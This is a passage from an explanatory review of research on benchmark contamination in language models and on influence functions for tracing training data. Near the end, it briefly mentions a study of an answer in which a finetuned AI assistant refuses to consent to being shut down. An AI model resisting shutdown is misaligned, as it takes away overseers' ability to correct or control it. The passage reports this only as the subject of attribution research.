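It is also unclear whether the gains are shallow. TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, consists of difficult detective stories, and Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, where random guessing would give about 24%. A model scoring so close to chance might become noticeably better at solving mysteries without its score changing. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of school science questions, so there was little reason to expect practice with logic puzzles to help. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

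HumanEval is the only good control, and its results contradict the claim. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger improvement than on MBPP itself. This isn't shallow generalization by the team's own definition. The team argues that the model had to generalize because the duplicates were varied and of high quality. Opus had written several different solutions to each task and commented every line of code, which sounds like good teaching material. The simplest reading is that the model got better at writing short Python functions.

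The team's main reply to doubts about their experiments is that the clean and contaminated models share a starting point, so neither earlier exposure to MuSR nor the limits of the finetuning method should produce a gap between them. This is a good answer, but it doesn't address the natural rate or the controls.

Spiesberger and colleagues also expect closed models to have more contamination than Olmo 3, because their corpora are larger and developers increasingly have language models rewrite existing texts. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) supports part of this with evidence that synthetic data is one way programming benchmarks leak into training. But a larger corpus contains more duplicates without necessarily having a higher rate of them, and the experiments used a rate. To show that duplicates explain part of the rise in scores over time, someone would have to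 measure how common they were in older and newer corpora. Spiesberger and colleagues present this part of their argument as a hypothesis and warn against concluding that benchmark progress is illusory.

A more basic objection is that covering the test may not be a problem. Developers who want a useful model could try to include every common task in its training data. A user who needs a function that flattens a list doesn't care whether the model has seen one before. On this view, a high MBPP score is accurate because the training data covers such tasks so well.

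Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim, but they argue that developers who pursue it should say so, because people normally read a benchmark score as a measure of performance on unseen problems. They also consider it uncertain whether a model that handles every familiar task by combining similar examples would be as capable in practice as one that can handle new kinds of tasks. The first argument is convincing whatever one thinks of the experiments. Testing the second would require tasks with no equivalent in the training data, and researchers can at least search an open corpus for equivalents.

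## When copies in the training data raise a score

A copy of a test item in the training data raises a model's score only if the model still has the item memorised at the end of training and would have answered it wrongly without the copy.

Developers often estimate the effect by comparing a model's score on the benchmark items that overlap with its training data to its score on the rest. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trace this method to the GPT-3 paper. They note that Meta's estimates for Llama 3 include possible gains of up to 8 percentage points on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 14 on HellaSwag.

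This comparison can mislead because the two groups of items can differ in difficulty, as with StarCoderBase's results on MBPP. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about famous things like the Mona Lisa. These questions are easier, and people copy them onto websites more often. A model that has never seen the benchmark might answer 80% of them correctly and 50% of the rest. If all 300 are in another model's corpus and the copies have no effect, the comparison will still show a gap of 30 points. *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, describes the same problem for memorisation in general. In an ordinary corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because the sentence is simple or because the corpus repeats it.

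Researchers can solve this problem by inserting a random selection of the test items into the training data and leaving out the rest. The two groups should be about equally hard, so any large difference in the trained model's accuracy between them is an effect of the copies.

### More copies, larger models, more text

Bordt and colleagues pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted other groups of questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, placing each copy at random in a corpus of web text. The models had up to 1.6 billion parameters and answered by assigning a probability to each option.

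Before this, they had to remove near-duplicates within the benchmarks, because every benchmark they used contained questions that nearly repeated other questions or gave away their answers. Otherwise, a copy of one question in the training data could have helped the model answer a question in the held-out group.

The table lists the percentage of correct answers when each model trains on the compute-optimal amount of text. This is about 20 tokens per parameter, which a well-known study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model found to be the best use of a fixed computing budget. (The paper gives the size of the third dose as both 32 and 36 copies.)

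| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350M | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774M | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6B | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of a question in the training data raise accuracy by 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the two largest. The effect is large for so little text. One copy each of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data. The team didn't include a single-copy group, because in early trials one copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, too little to measure reliably.

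Training on more text reduces the gain from copies. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it was trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of text. At 15 times that amount, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Recent models are trained on far more than the compute-optimal amount. Bordt and colleagues estimate 17.5 times for the first OLMo-7B.

### How models forget a test question

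To find out why extra text helps, the team inserted all the copies early in a long training run. The compute-optimal amount of text for the 124-million-parameter model is 2.5 billion tokens, and the copies appeared between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. After another 2.5 billion tokens of clean text, the model still did better on every inserted group than on the held-out questions. After 12.5 billion, five times the compute-optimal amount, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies.

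The clean text has to be new. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the inserted questions shrank but levelled off above zero. In the runs with copies throughout training, the model retained questions best when their copies were spread evenly, even compared with copies concentrated near the end.

Bordt and colleagues then continued training a larger model, OLMo-7B, from an intermediate checkpoint. They inserted four copies of every question in four benchmarks, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Further training for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of that gain. Accuracy on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy was no longer significantly above the original level, while about two points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PiQA. OLMo-7B took about 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget a similar amount, which matches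 the ratio of their parameter counts.

Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the share of an update from step $t_1$ that is left at step $t_2$ is

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda).$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies old updates by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, only 5% of an update is left. In experiments on the small model, forgetting was always faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a rough lower limit on forgetting in runs too large for them to repeat. They calculate that almost nothing remains of the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training or the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's.

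Those parts of the corpus can still matter. As the team acknowledges, early updates affect everything the model learns afterwards. OLMo-7B presumably began to learn English grammar in the first 40% of its training and can still write English because later text reinforced it. Copies of a test question throughout the corpus reinforce it in the same way. Developers normally shuffle pretraining data, which spreads the copies out and so makes them harder to forget.

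The finding is also no reason to worry less about copies in the last stages of training. Mid-training and post-training data are the most likely to resemble test questions, and little or no new text follows them. For example, the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data came at the end of training.

### A replication with a leftover

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment on a more modern model. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 from scratch on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the compute-optimal amount, and ran ten unrelated experiments in the same training run to save money. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. They also checked that the data for one experiment had no measurable effect on the results of the others.

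When copies were spread over the whole training run, four copies raised accuracy by about one point and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. Another set of questions appeared only early in training, as in the first study. Much of the gain on these questions disappeared later in training, but those with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage even after the model had trained on five times the compute-optimal amount of clean text.

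Bordt and Pawelczyk write that the first study found the same thing, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that models can completely forget even 144 copies. Oddly, in their own study, four copies also left a significant effect, while intermediate numbers of copies didn't. They suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically in a way unrelated to the copies. If so, that difference might also explain the effect that remained at 144 copies. Neither study settles whether the effect ever reaches zero, but both indicate that a few copies add very little in a run this long.

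### Diluting the copies

Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models to study this kind of question on a larger scale. The main set has eight fully open models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. There are two models for each combination, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with insertions. The insertions include book passages, biographies and several test sets. The team randomly assigned each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed 7,540 matching documents from the ordinary text to keep the counts accurate.

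The training data for the 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token models contained the same insertions, repeated the same number of times, but the 500-billion-token model memorised them less well on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, because the insertions are a smaller share of the larger corpus. Forgetting could also explain it, since a longer run has more ordinary text between and after the copies. Either way, the number of copies alone is a poor predictor of how well a model will remember a text. The 8-billion-parameter models also needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones, as the earlier studies would suggest.

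Six further models were trained with the insertions in only one part of training. When the copies were all in the first quarter, the final model hadn't memorised them, and when they were all in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained with copies throughout. This last result differs from Bordt and colleagues' finding on spaced repetition, but the experiments aren't quite comparable. Wei and colleagues confined every copy to one quarter, while Bordt and colleagues compared questions whose copies happened to fall early, late or evenly.

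For some test sets, a single copy was enough for the models to begin memorising, but they learned little else from it. WinoGrande contains pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes the answer. In "The painting didn't fit through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the painting, but if "wide" is replaced with "narrow", "it" means the door. Models that had trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. They had probably learned to connect the sentence with its answer without using the word that determines the answer.

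When a question's format in the training data differed from its format in the test, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of copies rose. Finding a WinoGrande sentence in the corpus therefore doesn't show whether the copy raised or lowered the score. The Olmo 3 finetuning results on MuSR, where duplicates helped with held-out mysteries too, came from very different training, which used worked answers and several passes over the data.

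### When the model has to write out the answer

Most questions in these benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer correctly. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a set of competition problems where the model has to write a solution and the correct final answer. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on the compute-optimal amount of web text and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. They varied the number of copies from model to model, so the experiment compares separate models instead of groups of questions within one model.

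Up to ten copies of the test set barely changed accuracy, but at around 100 copies accuracy rose steeply. The test set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies are 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training data. In a corpus as large as Olmo 3's, reaching that share would take over 80,000 copies.

The loss on the test solutions is much more sensitive. For each number of copies $R$, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute $C$:

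$$L(C,R)=E(R)+C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}.$$

As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches $E$, which they call the irreducible error. Without copies, $E$ was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.0347. Almost all the models that trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594. According to the fitted curve, including one copy of the test set lowers this loss more than training on clean text with unlimited compute.

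The direction of this result is believable, but the claim about unlimited compute isn't. The curve is based on only five small models, each trained once. A loss of 3.594 per token also corresponds to a probability of only about 2.7% for each token in a solution (as a geometric mean). That seems far too low for the best possible model, since mathematical solutions are full of standard phrases and numbers from the question. The true limit on loss is probably much lower, and the models trained with one copy might not be below it.

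The result also doesn't mean that one copy raises the score, because the model has to produce a whole solution and small errors add up. If it gives each token of a memorised 400-token solution a probability of 99% and picks tokens at random according to those probabilities, it has a 1.8% chance of reciting the solution exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this effect when they made the choice of tokens more random. At high doses, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40, and it fell more for long solutions than for short ones.

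To check whether the models had learned any mathematics, the team tested them on problems that were either reworded with the same numbers or given new numbers that changed the answer. Accuracy was at most 0.04% on both versions, at all doses up to 316 copies. The copies clearly taught the models to recite. But even the models trained without copies scored no higher than 0.04% on the altered problems, so the models were too weak to solve competition problems. The test can't rule out that a model already able to do some algebra would learn more from 5,000 worked solutions.

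Training for longer on new text weakened the effect here too. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for clean models but raised it for contaminated models, because they forgot the solutions faster than they learned anything useful. The loss rose from about 32 copies upward in the 34-million-parameter model and from only one copy in the 93-million-parameter model.

In *The Contamination Paradox*, a short paper, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to explain why some studies find strong effects and others almost none. They propose that memorisation depends on the model's capacity and on how much memorising the test set would lower its training loss. This reduction is larger when the test set makes up a larger share of the corpus. The explanation fits the main results well, but the test set's share of the corpus can't account for differences caused by when it appears in training.

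### Effects that return after post-training

These studies mainly tested models straight after pretraining, but most people use models that have also had post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) started with four open-weight models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Google's Gemma 3. They trained each one on a further 25 billion tokens, once with clean text and once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the first 2 billion tokens.

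Accuracy on the test sets jumped when the copies appeared, then fell back. By the end, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. The team then gave both kinds of model the same clean post-training, using the benchmarks' training questions. One version used supervised finetuning on worked answers, and the other used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to each question.

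The gap came back after post-training, whether by finetuning or reinforcement learning. The contaminated models were more than 2 points ahead on both benchmarks, with one exception, and the largest gap was about 4 points. Finetuning usually restored more of the gap than reinforcement learning did.

Kocyigit and Yildirim also used two control benchmarks, HumanEval and GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions. After finetuning, the contaminated models had almost no extra advantage on the controls, which suggests that the gap on the original questions came from memorization. After reinforcement learning, they were ahead on the controls too, though by less. The team suspects that the test sets were simply good training material. They had also inserted the questions with the prompt they later used for testing, which could have helped the models with any question in that form.

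A single gap of this size is not conclusive. MBPP has 500 test problems, so if the errors of the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is around 3 points. The team's error bars also leave out the variation between repeated training runs. But the gap appeared in nearly every combination of model, benchmark and method, which is better evidence than any single result.

This qualifies the forgetting result but doesn't overturn it. After the copies, the models trained on about 23 billion clean tokens, which is 0.3 to 2.3 times the compute-optimal amount for their sizes. Bordt and colleagues needed five times the compute-optimal amount for complete forgetting. The experiment doesn't show that the gap would return after a much longer run. It does show that equal scores after pretraining don't prove a model has forgotten the test items, because training on clean questions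 of the same kind can make the copies raise its score again.

Finetuning a very heavily contaminated model can raise its loss on the test set. When Schaeffer and colleagues finetuned their models on MATH's training problems, the loss on the test problems fell for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of them and rose for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models had memorised a lot of the test text, and finetuning overwrote some of it.

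### Practice without any test questions

A model can also gain an advantage on a benchmark without training on any of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task, which, according to their paper's title, "confounds evaluation and emergence". One developer might include thousands of multiple-choice questions in a model's training data while another developer includes none. The first model will then be better at MMLU's format even if it knows no more than the second.

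One of the ten experiments by Bordt and Pawelczyk shows how strong the effect of such practice can be. They replaced 0.09% of the training data with computer-generated arithmetic word problems, then tested the model on new problems from the same generator. None of the solutions to the test problems appeared in the training data. The table lists the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps required.

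| Training data | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| With practice problems | 99.6 | 78.9 | 51.5 | 9.1 | 6.4 |

The practice problems had at most ten steps, so the small gain on 12-step problems is a sign that the model learned a method. The higher scores accurately measure how well the model solves these problems, but they would be misleading as evidence that it had become better at mathematics in general.

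Exact search can't detect this kind of advantage, and neither can random insertion of test items. Comparing dirty and clean items also fails, because practice helps with all the questions on a test and would raise scores on both groups. To compare two models fairly, researchers could give both the same practice before testing, which would remove much of the difference in preparation.

### Detectors that never see the corpus

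Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they have to look for traces of a text in the model's behaviour. Membership inference is the task of deciding from a model's predictions whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the text, assuming that a model predicts a text better if it has trained on it. With fully open models, researchers can check these decisions against the training data.

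That check needs seen and unseen texts that are otherwise similar. An earlier benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as training texts and later ones as unseen texts, so a detector could succeed just by picking out articles that mention recent events. Pythia offers a fairer test because the creators of the Pile set aside some documents at random. Wei and colleagues report that most methods do only marginally better than guessing on this test, and they cite a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues as finding that the methods work well only for texts with many copies.

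Their own results agree. The table gives the detector's AUC on passages from little-read books, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies in the training data | Loss alone | Best of four methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
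| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, a method that judges whole datasets instead of single texts. CoDeC measures how well a model predicts an item on its own and then with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The added item usually helps when the data is unfamiliar, but when the data is familiar it adds little and can disturb what the model has memorised. The contamination score is the share of items that the model predicts worse when the other item is included.

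On models with known training data, including Pythia and OLMo, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%. This AUC isn't comparable to the figures for Hubble, because it counts each dataset as one case. The unseen datasets were also all newer than the models' training data, and many were of a different kind, so CoDeC may partly be detecting those differences.

Results from OLMo-7B's checkpoints suggest that the score reflects familiarity with a type of text. Training datasets already scored high after 10,000 steps, about 2% of the way through training, when the model hadn't yet seen most of the items and so couldn't have memorised them. After Zawalski and colleagues finetuned a model on some MMLU questions, MMLU questions it hadn't seen also got high scores. They say that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the corpus, since training on closely related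 data can have the same effect.

Contamination is even harder to detect in models that write out their reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that it can raise such a model's scores considerably while existing detectors find little or no trace of it.

A weak trace of the test items in a model is not evidence that they had little effect on its score. A detector compares texts the model trained on with similar texts it didn't, while the effect on the score is the difference between two models, one trained with the test items and one without. If training on half a benchmark improves a model equally on both halves, its score rises but a detector finds no difference between the halves.

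A copy can also leave a clear trace without raising the score. In the MATH experiment, a single copy lowered the loss on the solutions, but the models still couldn't solve the problems. A model that already gives "Leonardo" a probability of 97% might give it 99% after training on the quiz page. A sensitive detector could pick up that change, but the model would have answered "Leonardo" anyway.

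## What an influence function measures

Researchers who insert test questions into training data decide in advance which texts to measure. Someone who doesn't know where an answer came from would need the leave-one-out effect of every text in the corpus, which is how much the loss on the query would rise if the model were retrained without that text. The OLMo 2 corpus has more than three billion documents, so this would take about a century even if each retraining took one second.

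Influence functions estimate these effects from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, sometimes for datasets with as few as 24 points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

### Deriving the formula

The first step is to replace removal with a small change in weight. Suppose the trained model minimises the average loss on $n$ training texts. Giving one text $z$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$ changes the best parameters to

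$$\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Setting $\varepsilon=1/n$ counts the text twice, and setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ removes it. The formula gives the rate at which the parameters change with $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$. Using it to estimate the effect of removing the text assumes that this rate stays constant down to $\varepsilon=-1/n$.

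The second step is to find that rate. At the original optimum $\theta^*$, the gradients of all the texts average to zero, so their pulls on the parameters cancel out. Extra weight on $z$ adds a pull of $\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, and the parameters shift until the average gradient of the whole training set balances it. If the shift $\delta$ is small, the average gradient changes from zero to $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The new optimum is where $H\delta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0$, which gives

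$$\delta=-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The Hessian describes the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. It is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. In a direction where the loss curves sharply, a small shift in the parameters is enough to balance a given pull, but where it curves only slightly, they have to move much further. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same pull moves the parameters 100 times as far in the second. Multiplying the pull by the inverse Hessian gives the resulting shift.

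Leaving the Hessian out of an influence function can give the result the wrong sign. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular test image of a 7, but many of them made the model worse at recognising it.

The last step is to calculate what the shift does to the query. For a small shift, the loss on the query changes by the query's gradient times the shift, which is $-\varepsilon\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. The influence score is this expression without $-\varepsilon$:

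$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive score means that giving the text more weight lowers the loss on the query. Removing the text should then raise the loss by $I(z,q)/n$. Sign conventions vary between papers. Koh and Liang define influence with a minus sign, which gives helpful texts negative scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the sign given here.

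### A case small enough to check

A simple example is a model that always predicts the value of its single parameter $\theta$. The training values are 1, 2 and 6, the loss on a value $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, and the query is the value 1. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 3, where the loss on the query is 2. The gradient there is $3-x$ for each value, which is 2 for the query. The Hessian is 1, because raising $\theta$ by one raises every gradient by one.

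| Value removed | Its gradient | Score | Predicted change in query loss | New mean | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | +1.33 | 4 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | +0.67 | 3.5 | +1.125 |
| 6 | −3 | −6 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.875 |

The formula gets the signs and the order right, but not the sizes, for two reasons. First, removing one of three values is a big change. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the mean from 3 to 2, but the mean falls to 1.5. Second, the formula treats the query loss as a straight line when it is a curve. For the 6, these two errors almost cancel out, so the close match is partly luck. For the 1 and the 2, both errors make the prediction too small.

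Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. With a thousand copies of each value, the formula predicts that removing a single 6 will change the query loss by −0.002, which is correct to within 0.01%.

### Where a language model breaks the assumptions

The derivation depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Does it hold for a language model? |
|---|---|
| Training ended at a minimum of the training loss | No, developers stop earlier |
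| The loss curves upwards in every direction (a positive-definite Hessian) | No, some directions are flat or curve downwards |
| The change in weight is small | Yes for one document among billions, but not for a large part of the corpus |
| The examples act one at a time | Often not, since corpora contain many near-copies |

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the formula works at a strict local minimum of the loss, where it predicts how that minimum will move. The loss therefore doesn't have to be a single bowl with one lowest point, although people often think it does. But in a flat direction the formula divides by zero, and where the loss curves downwards, the predicted shift has the wrong sign.

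Reinforcement learning breaks another assumption, that the rest of the training data stays the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one example's weight changes what the model does next, and therefore the data it later learns from.

When the assumptions do hold, the formula can be useful. Koh and Liang trained a simple model on 20,000 hospital patients to predict which ones would be readmitted. They left only four children in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test data. For one of these mistakes, the four children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as any other patient's. The score was positive for the child who hadn't been readmitted and negative for the other three.

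For neural networks, researchers usually replace the Hessian in the formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For the loss that language models use, this matrix has no negative curvature. Researchers also add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction to avoid dividing by zero. Damping mostly affects the flat directions. With $\lambda=0.1$, a curvature of 100 becomes 100.1, but a curvature of 0.001 becomes 0.101, which makes the shift in that direction about 100 times smaller.

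### The proximal Bregman response

These changes make the formula computable, but it then estimates something other than the effect of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call the new quantity the proximal Bregman response. It starts from $\theta^s$, the parameters at which training stopped, and finds

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

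The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the new predictions on text $i$ are from the trained model's. For a language model, minimising this term amounts to training on the trained model's predicted probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. The second term changes the weight of $z$, and the third penalises moving far from the trained parameters. With $\varepsilon=-1/n$, the result is a model that predicts $z$ less well but is otherwise as close as possible to the original. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the modified formula exactly equals the rate at which this response changes at $\varepsilon=0$.

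In the example with 1, 2 and 6, suppose training had stopped at 5 instead of reaching 3. Removing the 6 and training to the end would lower the parameter to 1.5, but most of that fall, from 5 to 3, would have happened anyway if training had continued with all three values. Without damping, the proximal Bregman response moves only from 5 to 4.5, and the formula predicts 4.67. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, so in this respect they consider the response more useful than retraining.

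They tested the formula by removing 20 training examples, one at a time, from several kinds of network. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in loss for networks that classify handwritten digits. The correlation is 1 if the examples fall in the same order by both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
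|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With so few removals, the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the first and last columns is clear. Bae and colleagues also found that most of the mismatch with retraining came from starting at the trained parameters, from damping, and from training that hadn't finished. The straight-line approximation and the inexact calculation of the inverse contributed much less. In a small two-layer language model, unfinished training was the largest source.

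Koh and Liang had reported a much better result for a neural network, a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes. But their network had only 2,616 parameters, and they tested the 100 examples with the largest scores. They also continued training from the existing parameters, so their result is not evidence that the formula predicts the effect of retraining from scratch.

The difference matters for contamination. Suppose one quiz page is a model's only source for who painted the Mona Lisa, and the model has memorised it perfectly. A model trained without the page couldn't answer the question. But the finished model's loss on the page is almost zero, and so is the gradient, so the page gets a score near zero. Few texts are memorised this well, but a page with hundreds of copies in the corpus could be.

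A high score doesn't show that a text was in the training data, because anyone with the weights can calculate a score for any text, including one written after the model was trained.

Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for most uses, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples. This is convincing for mislabelled examples, where a person can check each one the method flags, but less so for the origin of an ability, which depends on what happened throughout training. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training. They tested how closely their scores match the proximal Bregman response, but not how well that response captures the training effects they want to understand.

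### Retraining is noisy too

Near-zero correlations with retraining may also occur because the effect of removing one example is too small to detect among the random differences between training runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, and concluded that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". The correlation between predictions and individual retraining runs was close to zero, but it approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of runs for each removed example.

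However, the predictions in this test came from unrolled differentiation, a method that takes more computation and follows an example's effect through every training step. The test therefore supports influence functions only indirectly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the two methods converge, up to a component in the flat directions, if training runs long enough and settles at a local minimum. In the concrete network, the two methods' predictions eventually had a correlation of about 90%. A language model that is trained on most of its corpus only once and stopped early is much further from meeting the proof's conditions.

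*LoRIF* (2026) includes a direct test on a language model, GPT-2 small, with 1,024 training sequences. The team trained 2,550 models: for each of 50 random seeds, one on all the sequences and 50 with one sequence left out. They then averaged both the scores and the measured effects of leaving sequences out over the seeds. The rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.36 and 0.40 for two fast versions of the formula. Averaging therefore reveals a real but modest signal when each text is about a thousandth of the training data instead of a billionth.

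The scores also vary from run to run. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two related methods gave the same example quite different scores when the order of the training data changed. Averaging over runs describes the corpus and training recipe, which helps a developer choose data, but someone who asks why Olmo 3 gave a particular answer needs scores for a single training run.

### Scores for groups of texts

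*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that most practical questions are about groups of training examples. For example, to find out whether contamination raised a benchmark score, it makes sense to remove every copy of the test questions from the training data. The usual estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' influence scores, which ignores how the members interact.

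Adding up the effects of removing individual examples can give the wrong answer for removing them together, even with three numbers. Removing the 2 raises the loss on the query by 1.125 if the 6 is still there, but lowers it by 0.125 if the 6 is already gone. Removing both changes the loss by −2. The two influence-function predictions sum to −1.33, and even the two true leave-one-out effects sum to only −0.75.

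Texts in a corpus typically interact through redundancy, as in the earlier example of ten copies of the quiz page. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, notes that influence scores may miss this, and tests groups of sentences by training 270 small models with different groups removed. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation gets sharply worse as more examples are removed. Redundancy also makes lists of top-scoring texts less informative, because the highest-scoring texts tend to resemble each other. Ten versions of the quiz page could fill the list and push out a different kind of text that also contributed.

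### Choosing what to explain

The query needs an answer as well as a question, and the choice of answer can completely change the ranking. If the answer is a whole sentence, such as "The Mona Lisa was painted by Leonardo da Vinci, an Italian artist of the Renaissance", its loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the influence score is also a sum over tokens. Only a few of those tokens name the painter, so training texts that help the model write this kind of sentence can score higher than texts about the painting.

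Using the loss on the single token "Leonardo" avoids much of this, but not all. The chemistry worksheet could still score highly, since it makes every name more likely. To separate knowledge of the painter from the habit of answering with a name, researchers can subtract the score for a wrong answer from the score for the right one. Sindlinger and colleagues call this the influence contrast. The scores below are invented:

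| Training text | Score for "Leonardo" | Score for "Michelangelo" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry worksheet | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Article about Florence | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The worksheet ranks first for the right answer alone, but contrasting that answer with a wrong one removes it. The result also depends on which wrong answer is used. Comparing "Leonardo" with "blue" would bring the worksheet back, because the worksheet makes names more likely than colours. A contrast is better for tracing a fact, but not for tracing the habit of answering briefly.

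If a model answers "Michelangelo" when the correct answer is "Leonardo", scoring texts against "Leonardo" finds those that would help correct the mistake, while scoring them against "Michelangelo" finds those that support it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) scores texts against the model's own answer, so a positive score there means that a text supports the model's prediction, whether or not it is right.

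Influence scores also depend on the model used to calculate them. Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which a finetuned AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, but they calculated the scores on a pretrained model. Their scores therefore estimate which pretraining texts make that answer more likely in the pretrained model, and don't account for what the assistant learned from finetuning.

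## Computing influence over a large corpus

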